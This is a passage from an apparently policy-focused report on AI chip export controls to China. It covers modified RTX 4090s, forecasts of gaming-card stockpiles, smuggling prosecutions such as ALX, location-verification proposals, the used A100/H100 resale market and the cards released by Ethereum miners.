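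The ban also protects Nvidia's prices. IAPS says chip makers have reason to make gaming cards worse at large AI jobs because they want businesses to buy the expensive data-centre products. Nvidia has limited the AI performance of some gaming cards in recent years. IAPS warns that the incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the only products that US firms could sell into China's AI market.

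### Rebuilding the card for a server

An unmodified RTX 4090 is poorly suited to servers. Most versions are at least three expansion slots thick, so a server built for eight slim cards has room for only a few. The RTX 4090's fans also blow hot air around inside the case, and its 24 GB of memory is small for AI work. IAPS cites news reports of Chinese workshops that add memory and change the card's shape, and of resellers who stockpile the modified cards.

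A technician heats the card until the solder melts, then lifts off the GPU and its twelve 2 GB memory chips. The technician moves the GPU to a new circuit board with room for memory on both sides. Twenty-four chips give it 48 GB, and modified firmware makes the extra memory usable. The finished card is two slots thick, with a flat cooler whose single fan pushes air out of the back of the server.

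Sellers listed these cards online in 2025 for roughly $2,500 to $4,500. At $3,500, a buyer gets about 14 GB of memory per $1,000, compared with 2.6 GB per $1,000 for an H100 at $31,000.

Rebuilding a card leaves the GPU's peak speed unchanged. Its memory bandwidth also stays at about 1,000 GB per second, because pairs of memory chips now share the same connections. A job that already fitted in 24 GB should therefore take just as long. Published tests come mostly from sellers and hobbyists, so the better evidence for the value of the extra memory is indirect. Dettmers and colleagues needed 48 GB to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model with QLoRA, about twice the size of model that fits on an ordinary RTX 4090. A linear extrapolation from Epoch AI's estimates for 24 GB and 32 GB cards gives a similar limit of 64 billion parameters for running a model on 48 GB. An owner of ordinary cards would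 have to split such a model between two of them and pass data between them through slow PCIe slots.

Export controls based on TPP don't account for the rebuilt cards' added memory, but a limit on memory would. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, it would take 27 rebuilt RTX 4090s to exceed the memory limit and 48 ordinary ones to exceed the speed limit.

Rebuilding also weakens the legal distinction between gaming cards and data-centre chips. BIS's exception depends on what the manufacturer designed and marketed the product for. Nvidia designed the RTX 4090 for gamers, and the workshop turns it into a server part after it has left the country.

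### What IAPS forecast for 2035

IAPS studied how many gaming cards a determined Chinese buyer could collect by 2035 and what AI work those cards could do. It ran simulations, reviewed the technical literature and interviewed specialists in distributed computing. The simulated buyer, called "the stockpiler", acquires as many high-end cards as it can under three sets of conditions.

In the baseline scenario, the stockpiler imports cards legally and avoids provoking the United States and its allies into stricter controls. IAPS considered this likely if controls on Chinese chip making largely worked and US policy on gaming cards did not change much. In the massive-investment scenario, the stockpiler spends heavily while keeping broad access to the market. IAPS treated this as an upper bound and called it implausible because imports on that scale would probably make BIS step in. In the improved-enforcement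 scenario, legal access shrinks and the stockpiler also has to buy from smugglers.

The simulations suggested that a well-resourced effort could collect hundreds of thousands of cards, or millions, within ten years. IAPS estimated that better policy and enforcement would cut the number to about a third. A million RTX 4090s would match the peak performance of about 330,000 H100s, a little under half of Cottier's trend figure for the largest data centre in June 2026. The RTX 4090s alone would draw up to 450 megawatts.

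IAPS found that high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and gave three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. At the prices given earlier in this report, an H100 has three times the TPP of an RTX 4090 but costs 19 times the gaming card's launch price, so the RTX 4090 offers about 6.5 times as much theoretical performance per dollar. If a smuggler charges double the launch price, the advantage drops to 3.2 times. It would disappear at a little over $10,000 per card.

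IAPS estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. It attributed the gap mainly to the gaming cards' lower peak speed and slower memory. Even at a fifth of the speed, a card that costs a tenth as much does twice the training per dollar spent on chips. Servers, cabling, engineers and electricity would reduce that saving. Three RTX 4090s, which together match the peak speed of one 700-watt H100, draw up to 1,350 watts.

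IAPS judged that the stockpile could quickly replicate GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and within five years supply the compute that IAPS expected GPT-5 to need, but that it would not be enough to keep up with the frontier. Public estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At the 9% and 46% of peak speed used in the previous section, 100,000 RTX 4090s would do that much work in 15 to 78 days. Slow links between that many cards would lengthen the run, so 78 days is the safer estimate.

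Even so, gaming cards would only supplement China's other sources. The stockpile would probably provide at most a fifth of the compute that IAPS expected from chips made in China. IAPS thought that any large effort to collect gaming cards would depend mostly on whether good Chinese chips were available, and also on how easily buyers could smuggle data-centre chips or rent them abroad. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access addresses the rental loophole.

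IAPS advised BIS to keep the distinction between consumer and data-centre products for now. A purely technical definition would be better in principle, but chip designers could work around every one IAPS knew of. The RTX 4090 D supports this argument, since Nvidia designed it to fall just under a precise limit. The weakness of the present distinction is that it depends on how the maker markets a card and ignores what the buyer does with it.

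IAPS's other recommendations are meant to make that distinction harder to exploit. It advised BIS to track where gaming cards go and to refuse the exception to companies on its blacklists, to their close associates, and for future cards that are well suited to large AI jobs. Exporters using the exception would have to investigate their customers. IAPS also wanted Congress to grant BIS's request for $223 million in fiscal 2025, up from $191 million. It suggested that chip makers end warranties and support for cards used in data centres, take more care with distributors, and make gaming cards more clearly different from server chips. Ending warranties would do little about rebuilt cards, but the advice on distributors applies directly to sellers.

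### The forecasts against later events

The stockpile forecast cannot be checked yet, because it runs to 2035 and there is no reliable public count of the gaming cards in China. Its assumptions are easier to judge. IAPS expected data-centre chips to pull away from gaming cards, and Nvidia's next generation did so quickly. The H100 was only three times as fast as the RTX 4090, but its successor, the B200, has a TPP of about 36,000, or 5.4 times that of the RTX 5090. On paper, that already exceeds the fivefold speed difference that IAPS forecast for 2035, although actual training speed may not follow TPP.

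IAPS also expected Chinese-made chips to be about as fast as high-end gaming cards. Huawei's Ascend 910C, from 2025, is faster, with a peak of about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 12,500, more than twice the RTX 4090's. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, mentions reported plans to triple China's AI chip output in a year, but also describes the country's manufacturing capacity as constrained. By IAPS's reasoning, better domestic chips reduce the incentive to collect gaming cards.

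Smugglers have meanwhile moved data-centre chips in large numbers. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months. An indictment described in the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) includes an order for 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million in total. If each held the usual eight GPUs, that is about $35,000 per H100. At that price, $1 billion buys around 28,000 H100s, which match the peak performance of about 85,000 RTX 4090s. Three months of smuggling at that rate therefore brings in close to the low end of IAPS's ten-year stockpile estimate. This comparison is rough, because smuggled chips sell at a premium and some were faster than the H100.

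Legal sales of the H200 also give large Chinese developers better options than building a supercomputer from gaming cards, so IAPS's baseline scenario describes the market less well than it did. IAPS's more modest finding, that Chinese buyers were probably already using US gaming cards for small and medium-sized AI jobs, has held up better. Small developers are the most likely to keep doing so, because they can't place bulk orders for H200s.

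### ALX Solutions

According to the Justice Department press release *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, used their company, ALX Solutions, to export GPUs to China from October 2022 to July 2025 without the required licences. They founded the company, based in El Monte, near Los Angeles, shortly after the Commerce Department began to require licences for such chips. The account that follows is based on prosecutors' allegations.

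The BBC, citing court documents, reports that a shipment US customs officers checked in December 2024 contained H100s and GeForce RTX 4090s. ALX had sent at least 20 earlier shipments, all to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia, which the Justice Department describes as common transit points for goods bound for China. Those companies never paid ALX, which instead received money from firms in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. The Justice Department says that ALX put a false label on the December shipment and that neither the company nor the defendants ever applied for a licence.

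The best-documented purchases were of H100s. OpenVoiceNews' *Two California-Based Chinese Nationals Charged Over Illegal Export of AI Chips* (2025) reports that ALX bought more than 200 of them from Super Micro Computer between August 2023 and July 2024, and declared that they were for customers in Japan and Singapore. A 2023 invoice for more than $28.4 million named a customer in Singapore. A US export control officer there could not confirm that the goods had arrived, and found that the company did not exist at its listed address. Two hundred H100s would cost only $6 million to $7 million, so either the invoice covered a lot of other equipment or the count is far too low.

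Buyers of the RTX 4090s would not have needed a cover story, because anyone in the United States can legally buy one. The offence is exporting it to China without permission. FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, calls this a significant loophole, since Chinese firms operating in the United States can freely buy even the most advanced US chips. Prosecutors can then charge only the illegal export, not the use of the chips. A CBS News investigation, summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), found the same gap in larger deals, with some Chinese-owned companies in the United States leasing or selling advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

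The ALX case seems to have ended in at least one conviction. *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (Clough, 2026) reports that a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in January 2026 to conspiring to export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars". *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a Chinese national was sentenced in June to one year and one day for the same kind of conspiracy. The court district, charge and sums match the ALX case, so this was very probably one of its two defendants. The original charge carried up to 20 years.

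### What a seller has to notice

BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance for exporters includes a list of red flags. Some concern the buyer, who may refuse to say what the product is for, have little business background, or be in a line of business that doesn't fit the order. Others are an offer of cash for something expensive that buyers normally finance, a refusal of routine installation or training, and a freight forwarder's address as the final destination. Several of these fit ALX, but the evidence was spread among different people.

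| Fact about ALX, as alleged | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|
| Founded shortly after the licence requirement began | any supplier, from company records |
| Three known employees and apparently no website | any supplier |
| Singapore customer missing from its listed address | a supplier that checked the address |
| Over 20 shipments to freight forwarders | customs and the shipping companies |
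| Payments from Hong Kong and China, none from the recipients | ALX's bank |
| Phone messages about evading the law through Malaysia | investigators, after seizing the phones |

The suppliers could not see the strongest evidence. But a $28.4 million order from a three-person company with no website should have prompted questions, and checking the customer's address would have exposed the problem. Super Micro told the BBC that it was firmly committed to complying with US export rules and would not comment on the case. The complaint named Geng and Yang and did not charge the company.

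Whether a sale is legal can depend on what the seller knew. US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness when someone consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning more. A supplier therefore can't protect itself by declining to ask where the chips are going after a buyer has raised suspicion. BIS advises sellers who see a red flag to look into it, and to hold off on the sale or consult BIS if the doubt remains. If there is no red flag, the seller can generally accept what the customer says without verifying it.

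According to the advisory on Mondaq, going ahead with a deal while knowing that it breaks the export rules is itself a violation, even for a foreign company that buys chips already outside the United States. Many other export violations require no proof of knowledge, although knowledge increases the penalty. Civil fines can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties can reach $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

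These rules require almost nothing of a shop that sells gaming cards, because the shop isn't exporting and a customer who buys one RTX 4090 looks like any other gamer. An order for 200 cards, delivered to a freight forwarder, would look more suspicious, and the guidance would apply if the shop shipped them abroad. A smuggler can avoid this by buying from many shops and shipping the cards personally. That is slower than buying whole servers of H100s, which may be one reason the large smuggling cases involve data-centre chips.

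Even careful sellers depend on documents that a buyer can forge. In the $300 million case reported by the Los Angeles Times, prosecutors allege that Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles, gave manufacturers papers that named users in Malaysia and Singapore, where such servers need no US licence. A packing list showed 27 servers going to Kuala Lumpur, but according to the indictment, an associate soon emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China.

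Inspections can also fail. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* describes a separate scheme to send about $2.5 billion in US technology to China. According to the indictment, the contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, helped set up dummy servers for a US inspector in December 2025 after the real ones had already left for China. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Super Micro, which was not a defendant, has cut ties with him and the two others charged.

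### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The chip itself might show where it is when documents and inspections can't. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 with a companion bill in the House, would require location checks on advanced chips exported from the United States. The bill doesn't specify a method. Transformer describes a popular one that measures how long a chip takes to answer a message.

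A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key built into it. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, a round trip of about 17 milliseconds for light, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds cannot be in Shenzhen. One in Kuala Lumpur, roughly 300 km away, could reply in 3 or 4 milliseconds over a direct optical fibre. A slow reply proves less, since network congestion also causes delays. Unlike satellite positioning, the method works inside data centres, and it does not reveal the chip's exact location or the data it is processing.

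Its supporters say it would be cheap. Researchers at IAPS estimated that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months. The landmarks would also need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on H100s used ordinary cloud servers, which might cost less. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, says Nvidia's documentation shows that the necessary key is already in its processors.

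Chip companies object to the cost and the timetable. The bill gives them 180 days, while critics say that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. This objection matters less if the chips already contain the key. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and the lobby group TechNet called the requirements "burdensome" and asked for a review of technical feasibility first. A harder objection to answer is that foreign customers may distrust chips that a US law makes traceable and buy from Huawei instead. Nvidia has said that its chips contain no kill switches or back doors, and the delay method requires neither, but this may not reassure wary customers.

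According to the advisory on Mondaq, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in 2026 with overwhelming support, and the Senate put a companion version into its annual defence bill. Both chambers must still agree on a text, and the president must sign it, before it becomes law.

The version introduced in 2025 would cover the top gaming cards, because it applies to chips under BIS's control codes for advanced chips, including 3A090, and the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 exceed that code's limit of 4,800. It would not cover the Chinese versions below that limit, cards already in China, or cards sold inside the United States, at least until someone exported them.

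It would also be much harder to enforce on gaming cards. The signed reply relies on a security feature that Nvidia supports on data-centre chips such as the H100 but not on its GeForce cards, so a gaming version would need new engineering. Data-centre chips run around the clock, so inspectors can ask why one has stopped replying. Most gaming cards are switched off for much of the day, and some are in computers that never go online, so a missing reply wouldn't show whether an RTX 4090 was in a rebuilt server in China or a home computer in the United States.

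## The resale market for used A100 and H100 chips

Data-centre chips reach the second-hand market a few years after launch, when their first owners replace them. In 2026 sellers asked from $2,500 to about $19,000 for a used A100 and roughly $15,000 to $35,000 for a used H100. An A100 is no faster than an RTX 4090, but it has more memory and much faster links to other GPUs. Some dealers in whole servers check the companies they sell to, but a person can buy a single card on an auction site with little more than a way to pay.

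### How chips reach a second owner

Nvidia now releases a new generation of data-centre chips almost every year. A large operator with a fixed supply of electricity can earn more from chips that do more work per watt, so it may replace older ones that still work. *Used GPUs for AI*, Philpot's overview for the Bitcoin-mining services firm Luxor Technology, names hyperscalers as the main source of used chips. Companies that shut down AI projects also sell them, as do Bitcoin miners who tried AI work and want to stop. Some of the stock has never been used. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026), a market study from a company that values equipment for lenders, reports that chips of the B200 generation began to appear in early 2026, mainly from cancelled orders and reassigned leases.

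Hyperscalers usually sell in bulk to firms that specialise in disposing of computer equipment. These firms erase the data, test the hardware and resell it. Refurbishers replace worn parts and may add a warranty. Philpot estimates that refurbished servers sell for 40–70% less than new ones, and finds that refurbished H100s sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more than untested ones. Brokers match buyers with sellers without necessarily owning any stock. Single cards mostly sell on eBay or on forums for people who run servers at home.

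Exchanges are the newest way to buy used chips. Compute Exchange, which already sold reserved GPU time, opened a marketplace for used A100s and H100s on 17 July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), a buyer submits a request, and the company finds a supplier and helps with shipping. The requests it had received ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, far more than a small developer needs. *The market behind AI hardware*, the home page of its rival Stoa, also describes a marketplace for institutions.

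The wholesale and retail routes sometimes overlap. In October 2026 the reseller Core 4 Solutions listed an entire decommissioned supercomputer on eBay. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* describes 300 racks holding 9,600 A100s, an asking price of $59.7 million, and free delivery by FedEx. The chips are equivalent to about 3,000 H100s, some 190 times the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring. The listing later ended, and Mint's *IT hardware reseller lists GPUs from decommissioned Nvidia supercomputer on eBay* found no confirmed sale.

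### Cards, modules and what a small buyer can run

Nvidia made the A100 and H100 in two physical forms. The PCIe version is a card that fits the expansion slot of an ordinary computer. The SXM version is a bare module that bolts onto a special server board, which supplies its power and connects four or eight modules through NVLink. A100 modules use the SXM4 connector and H100 modules use SXM5, so their boards aren't interchangeable.

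An SXM module is useless without the right board, which lowers the price of used A100 modules. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026), a price survey by a software consultancy, quotes a forum comment that an A100 SXM4 module can cost as little as $2,500 because "most can't do anything with them". A seller on another forum wanted $4,500 for the PCIe card with the same 40 GB of memory. H100 SXM5 modules cost more than the PCIe cards, probably because most H100 buyers are companies that want whole servers with fast links. Compute Exchange gives price ranges of $22,000 to $27,000 for the module and $16,000 to $20,000 for the card.

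Even a PCIe card takes some work to install at home. It has no fan, because server fans normally blow air through it, so the owner has to add one. It also has no socket for a monitor. The 80 GB A100 card draws up to 300 watts, less than an RTX 4090. An eight-GPU server needs much more power: Nvidia rates its own A100 server at up to 6.5 kilowatts, while a standard American household circuit supplies under 2. The owner would need new wiring and a way to remove as much heat as four electric heaters give off, or would have to rent space in a data centre.

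Warranties are short and usually end if the first buyer resells the hardware. IntuitionLabs found that the reseller ServerMonkey covers most servers for a year and that Alta Technologies covers most items for 90 days. ServerMonkey's warranty and Alta's optional three-year plan both lapse on resale. Nvidia publishes no standard warranty period for data-centre chips, so a buyer has to check the warranty on each unit. Philpot cites Meta's record of 148 GPU failures among 16,384 H100s in 54 days of training, or about 6% a year, although he gives 9%. At 6%, an eight-GPU server has roughly a 40% chance of at least one failure in a year. Nvidia's software reports the memory errors that a used chip has recorded, but the buyer has to rely on the seller for its running hours and past temperatures.

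Nvidia's data-centre drivers are free to download, and the GeForce licence's ban on data-centre use doesn't apply to the A100 or H100. Driver support eventually ends, though. Nvidia dropped the V100, the A100's 2017 predecessor, from version 13 of CUDA, the software that AI programs use to run on its GPUs. IntuitionLabs found 32 GB V100s at $600 to $1,200, but buyers have to stay on older software. The A100 still has full support.

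### Asking prices and completed sales

Almost every published price for a used A100 or H100 is either an asking price or a dealer's estimate. IntuitionLabs tried to collect eBay's records of completed sales, but the site blocked its software. Two companies claim to know what A100s actually sell for. Standard Mobile Company, a reseller, gives $2,800 to $4,500 in *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), while Barkr gives $10,000 to $15,000. Neither publishes the sales behind its figure.

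Estimates for the H100 are closer together but still differ by a factor of two. *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, by the equipment-disposal firm HOBI, reports $15,000 to $20,000. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, gives $25,000 to $35,000 for a used H100 and about $31,000 for a new one, so some sellers apparently ask more for a used chip than a new one costs.

| Chip | Price per GPU | Kind of figure | Source |
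|---|---|---|---|
| A100 40 GB, SXM4 | about $2,500 | forum comment, August 2026 | IntuitionLabs |
| A100 40 GB, PCIe | $4,500 | private asking price, April 2025 | IntuitionLabs |
| A100 40 GB, refurbished | about $7,800 | dealer's asking price, early 2026 | Philpot |
| A100 80 GB | $7,000–9,500 | Compute Exchange estimate, third quarter of 2026 | IntuitionLabs |
| A100 80 GB, PCIe | about $18,900 | dealer's asking price, early 2026 | Philpot |
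| H100, PCIe | $16,000–20,000 | Compute Exchange estimate, third quarter of 2026 | IntuitionLabs |
| H100, SXM5, unused | $18,000 | private asking price, December 2025 | IntuitionLabs |
| H100, SXM5 | $22,000–27,000 | Compute Exchange estimate, third quarter of 2026 | IntuitionLabs |
| H100 in a used eight-GPU server | $18,750–22,500 | server price of $150,000–180,000, divided by eight | Philpot |

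Resale prices differ partly because of memory, physical form, warranty and the quantity sold. A dealer who sells one card with a guarantee has costs that a company clearing out a warehouse doesn't. A patient buyer with technical skills would probably pay closer to the lower prices.

Chinese prices are much higher. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that A100 servers had roughly tripled in price, to as much as 600,000 yuan ($82,000), after the authorities acted against smuggling. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 80G used complete system quoted at 1.16 million* reported that by October a seller wanted 1.16 million yuan for a used server with eight 80 GB A100s and no warranty. That is about $159,000 at the same exchange rate, or $20,000 per chip, compared with Compute Exchange's $7,000 to $9,500. A September quote for an H100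 server was 3.4 million yuan, about $465,000. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 complete machine 3.4 million, 5090 hundred units 455,000* warns that a single quote doesn't establish a market price, but even half that price would exceed what a used H100 server costs in the United States.

There is no public estimate of how many used A100s and H100s are resold. Standard Mobile Company values the GPUs that AI upgrades displaced in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion, but doesn't explain how it reached that figure. That would equal 1.2 million A100s at $3,500 each or 210,000 H100s at $20,000 each. Nodestream, a broker, says it has closed $330 million in hardware deals, but that total may include new equipment and the Bitcoin-mining machines its parent company has sold for years.

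### Is second-hand demand strong?

The resale price of old chips affects how quickly their owners should write off the cost. Large cloud companies mostly spread the cost of a server over five or six years. Critics think AI chips lose their value sooner, but Nvidia answers that older chips find new buyers who use them for less demanding work.

Barkr's index supports Nvidia's side. It sets resale prices in July 2024 at 100, and it reached 118.2 in March 2026, its highest value so far. A simple average of prices would mislead, because it would jump whenever more of the expensive new chips came up for sale. Barkr therefore uses a hedonic regression, a statistical method that separates the effect of what is for sale from the effect of when it is for sale. Barkr doesn't publish its equation, but a common form is:

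log(price) = effect of the GPU model + effect of the month + error

Only the month effects go into the index, so a change in the mix of GPU models shouldn't move it. The data combine public listings with Barkr's private transaction records, and Barkr doesn't say how much comes from each. If most of the data are listings, the index largely measures asking prices. Barkr also sells valuations to lenders who accept GPUs as collateral, so a stable market is good for its business. But it guarantees those valuations, with backing from the insurer Munich Re, so it has reason not to set them too high.

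*AI Chip Lifespans* argues the opposite, that resale doesn't justify a life of five or six years. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that it could do so only if there were enough buyers, new chips arrived slowly enough for the market to absorb the old ones, and rental prices were healthy. He thinks none of these conditions holds. Nvidia sells over $115 billion of data-centre products a year, far more than buyers of old chips could take up, and most companies rent their computing anyway. A used H100 also needs power, cooling and expert staff, so the potential buyers are largely the same companies that are trying to sell.

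His evidence on rental prices dates from December 2025, when an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour and an A100 for $1.35. He concluded that both prices had fallen to little more than the chips' running costs. But at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, an A100 and its share of the server use about 16 cents of power an hour, 12% of the rental price. Buildings and staff add to the running costs, but prices still had room to fall. He also cites a price index in which Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are about 25 times as efficient as the H100. Philpot says that this figure applies to particular inference jobs, and on TPP per watt the B200 is only about 1.6 times as good.

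Rental prices then rose. IntuitionLabs quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that the price of a one-year H100 contract went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* adds that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Rental prices, the test that Kshirsagar could check most directly, therefore now favour Nvidia. Barkr's index and the Chinese prices do too, although the crackdown on smuggling explains much of the Chinese prices.

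The case for the accounting depends on which asking prices one believes. A company that bought an H100 for $31,000 in late 2023 and wrote it off evenly over six years would value it at about $15,500 by late 2026, and almost all the H100 prices above are higher. For the A100, Standard Mobile Company gives a new price of $10,000 to $15,000 in 2023, so the same method leaves $5,000 to $7,500. Its own resale figures are well below this and fit Princeton CITP's view, while Compute Exchange's range for the 80 GB version is above it. On balance the 2026 data support the industry's view, but they come from a year of shortage. Philpot expects the chips that companies are installing now to reach the second-hand market in much larger numbers between 2028 and 2030, which will be a better test of the argument.

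### What an eight-A100 server can do

The most useful purchase for a small company is probably a complete server with eight A100s. Core 4's asking price works out to $49,750 for each of its 1,200 servers, including a share of the racks and networking. Someone with the right skills could spend less. Philpot found a board with eight A100s on eBay for about $14,500, though the buyer would still have to supply the rest of the server. Eight 80 GB chips at Compute Exchange's prices cost $56,000 to $76,000 before any other parts.

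Either version provides 8 × 4,992 = 39,936 TPP, or about 2.5 H100-equivalents. Eight RTX 4090s would be slightly faster and cost $12,800 at launch prices, but they would have only 192 GB of memory in total. The table applies the memory formulas for home fine-tuning to the whole server, using the size that Dettmers and colleagues measured for compressed weights.

| | Eight 40 GB A100s | Eight 80 GB A100s |
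|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 320 GB | 640 GB |
| Largest model, full fine-tuning | about 27 billion parameters | about 53 billion |
| Largest model, LoRA at 16 bits | about 160 billion | about 320 billion |
| Largest model, QLoRA | about 440 billion | about 890 billion |

These are upper limits, because working data also take up memory and the software has to divide the model neatly among eight chips. Even so, the server with eight 80 GB chips could in theory fine-tune a compressed copy of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

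The server is also fast enough for substantial fine-tuning. Its peak is about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Fully fine-tuning a 20-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or about 3 hours at 46% of peak and 15 hours at 9%. The electricity would cost between $4 and $20. The server is too slow to pretrain modern models. Repeating Meta's pretraining of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 would take 20 years at 46% of peak, although the server could train a model that matches GPT-2 in about 10 hours.

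Under the draft treaty, nobody would have to declare this machine, or even a pair of them.

### What sellers check

Brokers have begun to advertise customer screening. When Nodestream (2026) opened its marketplace in August, it said that buyers and sellers must verify that their company is real and who is behind it, pass money-laundering and export-control checks, and prove that they have the funds. Nodestream also traces hardware by serial number. Stoa promises "verified counterparties" and holds the buyer's payment until delivery. Compute Exchange (2026) mentions qualified suppliers and independent GPU tests in its launch announcement but no checks on buyers, though it may well make some.

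Most of these checks protect the buyer and seller from each other, by making sure that the chips exist and work and that the seller gets paid. Only the export-control check concerns where the chips go afterwards, and the announcements don't suggest that brokers ask what the buyer intends to train. The claims also come from marketing material, and Nodestream doesn't say how many customers it has refused.

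On an auction site, a buyer needs an account, a delivery address and a payment that clears. The US INFORM Consumers Act, in force since 2023, requires online marketplaces to verify the identity of high-volume sellers, in order to make stolen and counterfeit goods harder to sell. It does not require them to verify buyers, and it counts only sales of new or unused consumer products, so a dealer in used A100s can fall outside it.

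Bulk sales between businesses are easier to screen, partly because a check costs less relative to the price. If a proper check on a company took $1,000 of staff time, it would add 2% to the price of a $50,000 server and 40% to that of a $2,500 module. Bulk deals also take weeks, which leaves time to ask questions, and dealers can verify more about the buyer. The buyer of a single card needs only a desktop computer, but a company that wants fifty servers needs over 300 kilowatts of power and somewhere to put them. A dealer can ask for the address and the electricity contract, and later confirm that the servers arrived.

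Much of the trade is already in whole servers. In Barkr's early data, eight-GPU servers sell about four times as fast as single PCIe cards, because companies buy by the server. Some lenders go further than any broker and require remote monitoring to confirm that the GPUs securing a loan are still running. This lets them notice if the hardware disappears, whereas a dealer who has been paid in full has no commercial reason to keep track of it.

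Screening by brokers still depends on the seller wanting it and the buyer's documents being genuine, which was the weak point in the alleged ALX scheme. A smuggler who bought a used H100 server in the United States and sold it at the quoted Chinese price could make almost $300,000 before expenses, enough to pay for a convincing front company. Brokers also check only the sales they handle, so a buyer who passes can then resell the same chips on eBay.

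## Ethereum miners' graphics cards after 2022

The largest release of second-hand graphics cards probably came from cryptocurrency miners. Until September 2022, miners used about 15 to 20 million cards to mine Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency. A software update then ended Ethereum mining overnight. In theory, the cards together had the computing power of up to about 1.2 million H100s, but most of them sat in machines poorly suited to training AI models.

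### How mining worked and why it stopped

The many computers that keep a cryptocurrency's record of payments need a way to agree on the next block of entries. Ethereum originally used proof-of-work, in which miners' computers guessed numbers until one guess passed a test. The winner added the block and collected a reward in ether, Ethereum's currency. The network adjusted the difficulty to keep the time between wins at about 13 seconds, however many machines were guessing, so a miner's income depended on its hash rate, the number of guesses it made per second, relative to everyone else's.

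Bitcoin miners use chips that only do mining. Ethereum's designers chose a mining test that constantly reads a large file from memory, which suits the fast memory on graphics cards. A few companies sold specialised Ethereum machines anyway, but graphics cards did most of the mining.

According to *The Merge*, the Ethereum project's own account, the network replaced mining with proof-of-stake on 15 September 2022. Under proof-of-stake, people who lock up a deposit of 32 ether take turns adding blocks. This system had run in parallel since December 2020. Kitco News' *Ethereum is now officially proof-of-stake following the successful Merge* (2022) reports that the switch took place when the network reached a preset total of mining difficulty, at 06:42:42 UTC. Mined blocks were no longer valid from then on, so miners' income from Ethereum fell to zero at once.

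Other coins paid far less. *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (Tom's Hardware, 2022) reports that an RTX 3090, a high-end gaming card from 2020, grossed about $2.80 a day before the Merge. Hours afterward, the best alternative in its test paid $0.65 a day, while the card used $0.80 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. *The Power of Ethereum's Merge* (DSHR's Blog, 2022) found the following month that no coin was profitable at that electricity price, even without counting wear on the card.

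### How many cards it released

No one registered miners' cards, but the network's hash rate gives an estimate:

number of cards ≈ network hash rate ÷ hash rate of a typical card

*The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) puts Ethereum's hash rate at 873.9 trillion guesses per second (TH/s) on 7 September 2022. The number of cards this implies depends on the typical card's speed, which is hard to determine. Tom's Hardware's *Best Mining GPUs Benchmarked and Ranked* (2021) tested 30 models, with speeds from 25 million to 106.5 million guesses per second (MH/s). The table shows how many cards the network would have needed if every miner had owned the same model.

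| Card | Memory | Hash rate | Cards needed | H100-equivalents in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 106.5 MH/s | 8.2 million | 1.2 million |
| RTX 3080 | 10 GB | 93.9 MH/s | 9.3 million | 1.1 million |
| RTX 3070 | 8 GB | 61.3 MH/s | 14.3 million | 1.2 million |
| AMD RX 580 | 8 GB | 29 MH/s | 30 million | 0.4 million |
| GTX 1060 | 6 GB | 25 MH/s | 35 million | 0.3 million |

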